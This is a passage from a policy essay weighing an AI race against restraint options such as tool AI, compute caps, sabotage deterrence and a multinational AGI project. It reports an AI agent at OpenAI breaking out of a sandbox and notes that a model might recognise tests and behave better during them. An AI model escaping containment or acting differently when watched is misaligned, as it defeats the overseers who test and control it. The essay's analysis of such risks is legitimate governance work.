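There are good reasons to doubt that any of this would happen. Israel bombed nuclear programmes in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's programme before China's first nuclear test in 1964 and decided against it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science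 fiction until it is too late to attack.

The same authors note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Those leaders would also have to act on poor information. Governments can't measure AI capability the way they can count missiles by satellite, so two of them could easily disagree about who was ahead. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, which gives the United States and China another reason to fight over it. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues consider whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI arrives.

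War could happen even if superintelligence never gave any country decisive power. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that after a race America might be able to win a war against China only with heavy losses, or the two might end up in a standoff like the Cold War. America would then have taken the risks of racing without gaining the power to spread its values.

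*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the leading country could lower the danger by showing that it would not trample its rivals. They might accept an outcome they dislike if they were confident enough of surviving it that war looked worse. Such reassurance is hard to combine with a strategy whose stated purpose is to spread democracy. Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China would be more reassuring than Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991".

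With A at 50, if racing adds a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that counts as a catastrophe, the break-even risk of losing control falls from 20 to 16 per cent. If racing also brings a 20 per cent chance of backsliding, the break-even risk falls to 7 per cent. And if restraint would sometimes produce a balance of power, in the proportions used earlier, racing is the worse choice even with no risk of losing control.

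A supporter's best reply is that restraint would usually give China the lead. If democracies would lead only 30 per cent of the time under restraint, with the other 70 per cent split evenly between Chinese leadership and a balance of power, racing would again justify up to an 8 per cent risk of losing control, even with all the same drawbacks. The case for racing then depends less on how bad China's values are than on how much of their lead democracies would lose through restraint.

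## What else could protect democratic values?

Governments could hold back AI they cannot control, agree on limits with China, threaten to sabotage anyone who gets too far ahead, or build advanced AI together under rules that bind the strongest member. Altman was therefore wrong to say in 2024 that there is "no third option". All of these options would give people in democracies some protection from foreign domination, but they would do much less for people under autocracies. The most detailed plan for democratic control is a joint project of several democracies, whose nine founding members would have only about 9 per cent of the world's population.

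### Tools instead of AGI

Tegmark proposes "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals, as the alternative to what he calls a suicide race. In *The Hopium Wars*, he wants each country to set binding safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Low-risk tools would face few rules. Companies could not deploy AGI until they had shown they could control it, and the standards would also cover the development of systems that might escape control. Tegmark would accept waiting decades for AGI because he thinks tool AI can provide almost everything people currently want from AI.

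He wants companies to prove safety with numbers, and gives the example of jet engines, which fail less than once in a million hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an AI system was equally reliable, a company would need about three million hours of testing without a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, that would take less than two weeks. But the result would mean little if the model could recognise a test and behave better during it, or if every copy had a flaw that appeared only outside testing.

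Tegmark expects America and China to adopt these standards out of self-interest, without needing a treaty first. Drug rules work this way because they protect Americans whatever China does. But a country that held back from building AGI could lose to one that didn't. Tegmark answers that whoever built AGI would lose control of it, so his plan works only if both governments believe him. One commenter on his essay thinks the solution is an agreement, but notes how badly treaties have worked for nuclear weapons and the climate.

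Tool AI would also do little to stop repression. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of it. A drone army that perfectly obeyed one president would also count as tool AI. Tegmark also expects America and China to end up "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into following their standards. People in other countries, such as Indonesia, would be safer from runaway AI but would live under rules made by two foreign governments.

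### An agreement with China

A formal agreement could reduce the temptation to cheat. America and China could cap the compute used to train any model, ban research that leads directly to superintelligence, and check on each other by tracking chips. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Arms control has worked best when inspectors had something to count. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. A 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme after joining it. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could count them as they did missiles. New training methods would be harder to detect, as biological weapons were,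 because a small team can develop them in an ordinary building.

Better methods would weaken a cap on compute. Suppose the cap were 10²⁶ calculations, the size of the run that needed about 29,000 chips in the earlier example. If better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a sixth each year, then two years later about 800 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller projects. Governments would probably need to restrict research too, an uncomfortable power to give them in a free society.

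Forethought suggests a different deal, in which China would let America develop superintelligence alone. America would promise to share the power and benefits and to respect China's sovereignty, and each side would track the other's chips or researchers. Forethought argues that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it, which is true for anyone who cares much more about getting a good share than about getting everything. But China would have to trust America to keep its promises after China had lost the power to enforce them, much as Stalin would have had to under the Baruch Plan.

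Smaller promises may be easier to keep. Each country could limit how many power stations it builds in a year, and the other could check this by satellite. If one cheated, the other could respond the next year, before falling far behind.

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed on very little about AI. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Before talks on AI planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested defining the most urgent dangers and sharing research. Those steps would be useful, but they fall far short of letting inspectors into data centres.

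An agreement of this kind would leave the Communist Party in power, but it would make it harder for the Party to dominate other countries and take away an American president's best excuse for a secret national project. It would therefore protect existing democracies better than it would promote new ones.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, a big change from "no third option". They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

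Under the proposal, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its AI passed each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or piece of a word as if it had to choose between eight equally likely options. But a model can become more capable without predicting text better, so a limit based on perplexity could have missed the progress between the three Claude Sonnet models that Kaplan compared.

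Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. In September an AI agent at OpenAI broke out of a sandbox (an isolated environment for running AI safely). Constantin reports that the company then halted work on its strongest models for a time, which OpenAI says hurt its competitive position. A lab may not be willing to accept that setback repeatedly while its rivals carry on. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get all the leading developers to agree.

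*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, which could bind labs that would never volunteer, though an American law would not apply to Chinese labs. In 2026, Altman repeated his call for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

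The limits would apply to the gap between AI and people, but would not directly restrict the gap between those who control AI and everyone else, which matters more for democracy. A government could build a surveillance state with AI well below the first threshold.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a harsher kind of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one country came close to AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage its project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals could start by spying and secretly interfering with training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

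This would protect democracies from a dominant China and other countries from a dominant America. Neither superpower would have to trust the other or approve of its values. But it would give the Chinese government something close to a veto over American AI. Countries such as Indonesia, which have little ability to sabotage anyone, would also have to rely on the superpowers to restrain each other.

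Timing is the weakest point of deterrence by sabotage. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the danger arrives, when a project close to superintelligence may look much like an ordinary one. A government might wait until it was too late to stop the project, or act too early and start a war over a routine training run.

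Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to America and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. An AI lab that kept copies of its models and methods could also recover, and it would have good reason to hide its next project.

### A project that binds its own members

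In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a version of democratic leadership that takes the danger from the leader seriously. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that this would make China more willing to join later.

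Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. America would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. The most important decisions, including what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

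Physical safeguards would back up the voting rules and make it harder for an American president to seize the AI. Half of the data centres would be outside America, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all of them. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of six.

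MacAskill argued in a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, but that five are unlikely to do so together. He added that each would want the AI's constitution to forbid helping a leader of any member country to seize power. Even a president who controlled the American government would then not have an AI loyal only to the president.

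*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) illustrates the point with a simple model. If each leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to make the project autocratic, and four leaders would have to cooperate to succeed, the chance of success is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

This assumes that each leader's choice is independent, but a war or an economic crisis could affect them all. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such a crisis, and each leader has an 80 per cent chance of turning authoritarian if it happens and a 13 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each leader's overall risk is still about 20 per cent, but the chance that all four turn authoritarian is about 4 per cent, some 26 times as high as if their choices were independent. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the essay, also points out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their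 own political opponents. A movement that won power in several member countries could therefore control the project without a conspiracy.

In the last section's example, racing was worth up to a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe if the winner had a 20 per cent chance of turning autocratic. Cutting that chance to even 4 per cent would raise the limit to 18 per cent. Someone who wants democracies to lead because of their values therefore has a strong reason to prefer a project like this to an American one.

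But the improvement depends on the safeguards working. America would need no other country's votes for most decisions, so one leader, rather than the model's four, would often decide. America's share of the votes could also grow, because companies could buy some of the project's shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23 per cent of the shares on offer and those votes lapsed, America would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. Only the requirement that six founders agree would then stop it from making the biggest decisions alone.

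It isn't obvious why America would join. MacAskill argues that joining would let America share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. Allies could also threaten to withhold chips or chip-making machines, or to start a rival project. But these threats would work only if they acted together before America had a decisive lead. Most of them now buy American AI and depend on American protection.

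Critics have called the plan dystopian, because it would let a small group of countries monopolise superintelligence. MacAskill admits there is a "huge tension" between the plan and his fear of concentrated power. He is confident only that it would be better than an American government project, and is unsure whether it would be better than regulated private companies. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

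The plan could also speed up the race. It would pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times as large as otherwise, in the hope of gaining a lead long enough to allow pauses. China would see a much larger American-led project that it was invited to join, but not as a founder, and it might well respond as it would to an American race for dominance.

### Intelsat and the case for temporary rules

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. America had the technology and money to build one alone in the early 1960s, but it chose to share control, mainly to gain more influence than the Soviet Union, especially in poorer countries.

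In 1964 America, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement on Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that America started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent, so America had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions the requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

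The network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That year the members began negotiating a permanent agreement, as they had promised. When it took effect in 1973, it capped America's share of the votes at 40 per cent and began moving management of the network away from an American company.

This is a rare example of a democracy giving up control of an important technology on schedule. Allies accepted an unequal deal in 1964 partly because they knew it was temporary. Forethought wants new laws and institutions for AI to also expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

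A temporary rule works only if the strongest member still needs the others when the rule expires. America needed foreign countries to build ground stations for the satellites, and it could not use a satellite network to overpower anyone. Superintelligence might let America ignore its partners. MacAskill's draft treaty would require a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If AI made research ten times faster, five years could bring fifty years of progress, and by then America might no longer need Dutch machines or Japanese chemicals to make its chips.

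Forethought suggests that some rules could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. That would bring the next negotiation forward if AI developed very quickly. The kill switches would still have to work then, or the other members would have nothing to bargain with.

MacAskill also wants to postpone some decisions that would be hard to reverse, an approach he calls "lock-out". One example is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Without the ban, the country that led in AI could claim most of the universe's resources before anyone had agreed how to share them.

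### A bargain between value systems

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target. If so, even a well-run coalition might miss it. In their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, they put more hope in bargains between people with different values, in which each side could give up what it cares about less to get what it cares about more.

Suppose one group mainly wants Earth and its surroundings to remain a good home for people, while another mainly wants to fill distant galaxies with happy digital minds. Each group values total victory at 100 points and defeat at 0. The first group gets 80 points from Earth and its surroundings and 20 from the galaxies, and the reverse is true for the second group.

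| Outcome | Value to the first group | Value to the second group |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of total victory | 50 | 50 |
| The same, with a 10 per cent risk of destroying everything | 45 | 45 |
| A shared future, in which each gets what it values most | 80 | 80 |

Each group would need more than an 80 per cent chance of winning to prefer fighting, even if the fight did no damage. Some bargains could do even better. For example, people who care only about happiness and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members were both very happy and very wise.

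The gains shrink when both sides want the same thing. If each group wanted as many galaxies as possible, half of them would be worth 50 points, the same as an even chance of winning them all. Two groups that both value worship but follow different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

America and China could have a lot to trade if the Communist Party mainly wanted to stay in power at home and Americans mainly wanted to be safe and free. They would have less to trade if Americans also cared about freedom in China, because both sides would then want to decide how the same people live. A government that cares about Chinese dissidents could ask for their release or their right to emigrate. But the dissidents would not be part of the negotiations, and the Chinese government could use them as bargaining chips.

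Threats could also ruin a bargain. If only one side cares about animals, the other can threaten to torture them unless it is given resources. The first side is then worse off whether it gives in or refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied this closely. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats could encourage people to make them.

Suppose that, in the example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the second group carries out a threat whose result the first group values at −300. The shared future is then worth 42 to the first group (0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 300), which is less than an even chance of victory is worth. The risk of such threats is the best argument for a dominant democracy over a balance of power, since a rival with no power cannot threaten anyone. But nobody could stop the dominant country from making threats of its own.

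Other dangers increase with the number of independent powers, because each might lose control of an AI or build a biological weapon. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill calls the case for concentrating power "not an insane view" for this reason. He still rejects it because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and hear too little criticism to correct them.

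Bargaining is therefore most promising for democratic values when all the groups involved can enforce a deal and have agreed to ban threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, but they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. A group with decisive superiority would not need to bargain, since it could take what it wanted.

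### What would outsiders agree to?

The founding countries of MacAskill's project would have about 760 million people, out of more than 8 billion in the world. MacAskill calls this "unjust to most of the world's population" but possibly the only feasible way to achieve international control. The project would offer countries that stopped training frontier models access to AI services, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the project. It would cut other countries off from trade in AI.

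The project would reserve 10 per cent for all cooperating countries, dividing half of it equally and half by population. If every country cooperated, Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, would get only about 0.2 per cent. It would need more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board, so it would have to buy the rest. New Zealand, with about 5 million people, would be a founder with access to a kill switch.

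MacAskill and Hadshar give several reasons not to start with a global democracy. America would be unlikely to accept one. Most of those whom the decisions would affect, including future people and animals, could not vote even in a global democracy. Moving from one ruler to 100 million voters also brings in far more moral views than moving from 100 million voters to 8 billion. The last argument is reasonable if the aim is to find good ideas, but it misses the point of consent, because an Indonesian without a vote gains no say when 100 million foreigners can vote.

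They also worry that global democracy would make authoritarian rule more likely. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of having a strong leader or the army run their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. But respondents were answering about their own governments, and someone who wants a strong leader at home may be especially opposed to a foreign one.

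Polls suggest that people in other countries don't particularly trust either the United States or China to regulate AI. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. People also tended to trust their own governments to do this, as 74 per cent of Indonesians did.

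America's advantage over China in the Pew survey is modest, and the survey predates Trump's threats to Greenland in January 2026. Pew also asked about regulating AI, which is a much smaller power than decisive superiority. Someone could trust the US government to regulate chatbots sensibly and still not want it to be able to disarm every other country.

Citizens of democracies don't seem eager to race either. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Only 9 per cent wanted AI developed as fast as possible. The result is more striking because Eric Schmidt founded the project to help America compete in technology.

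The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, found in 2025 that 64 per cent of Americans wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe and controllable or never built. A YouGov poll that year for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60 per cent of Britons supported a ban on AI smarter than people. Both organisations want tighter limits on AI, so they stood to benefit from these results.

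People answering these questions did not have to choose between a slower pace and a Chinese lead. Support for caution might fall if they did, much as support for a diplomatic settlement in the Iran experiment depended on whether the researchers offered one. Still, politicians who say they are racing for democratic values should explain why so few of their voters have asked them to race.

Asking governments for consent would be better than asking nobody, but it would not fully solve the problem, since an autocrat can agree to something that most of the country would reject. Timing also matters. While a coalition has only a bargaining lead, Indonesia can refuse its terms, or accept them for a few years and then reconsider. Once the coalition has decisive superiority, nobody could tell from Indonesia's agreement whether Indonesians wanted the deal.
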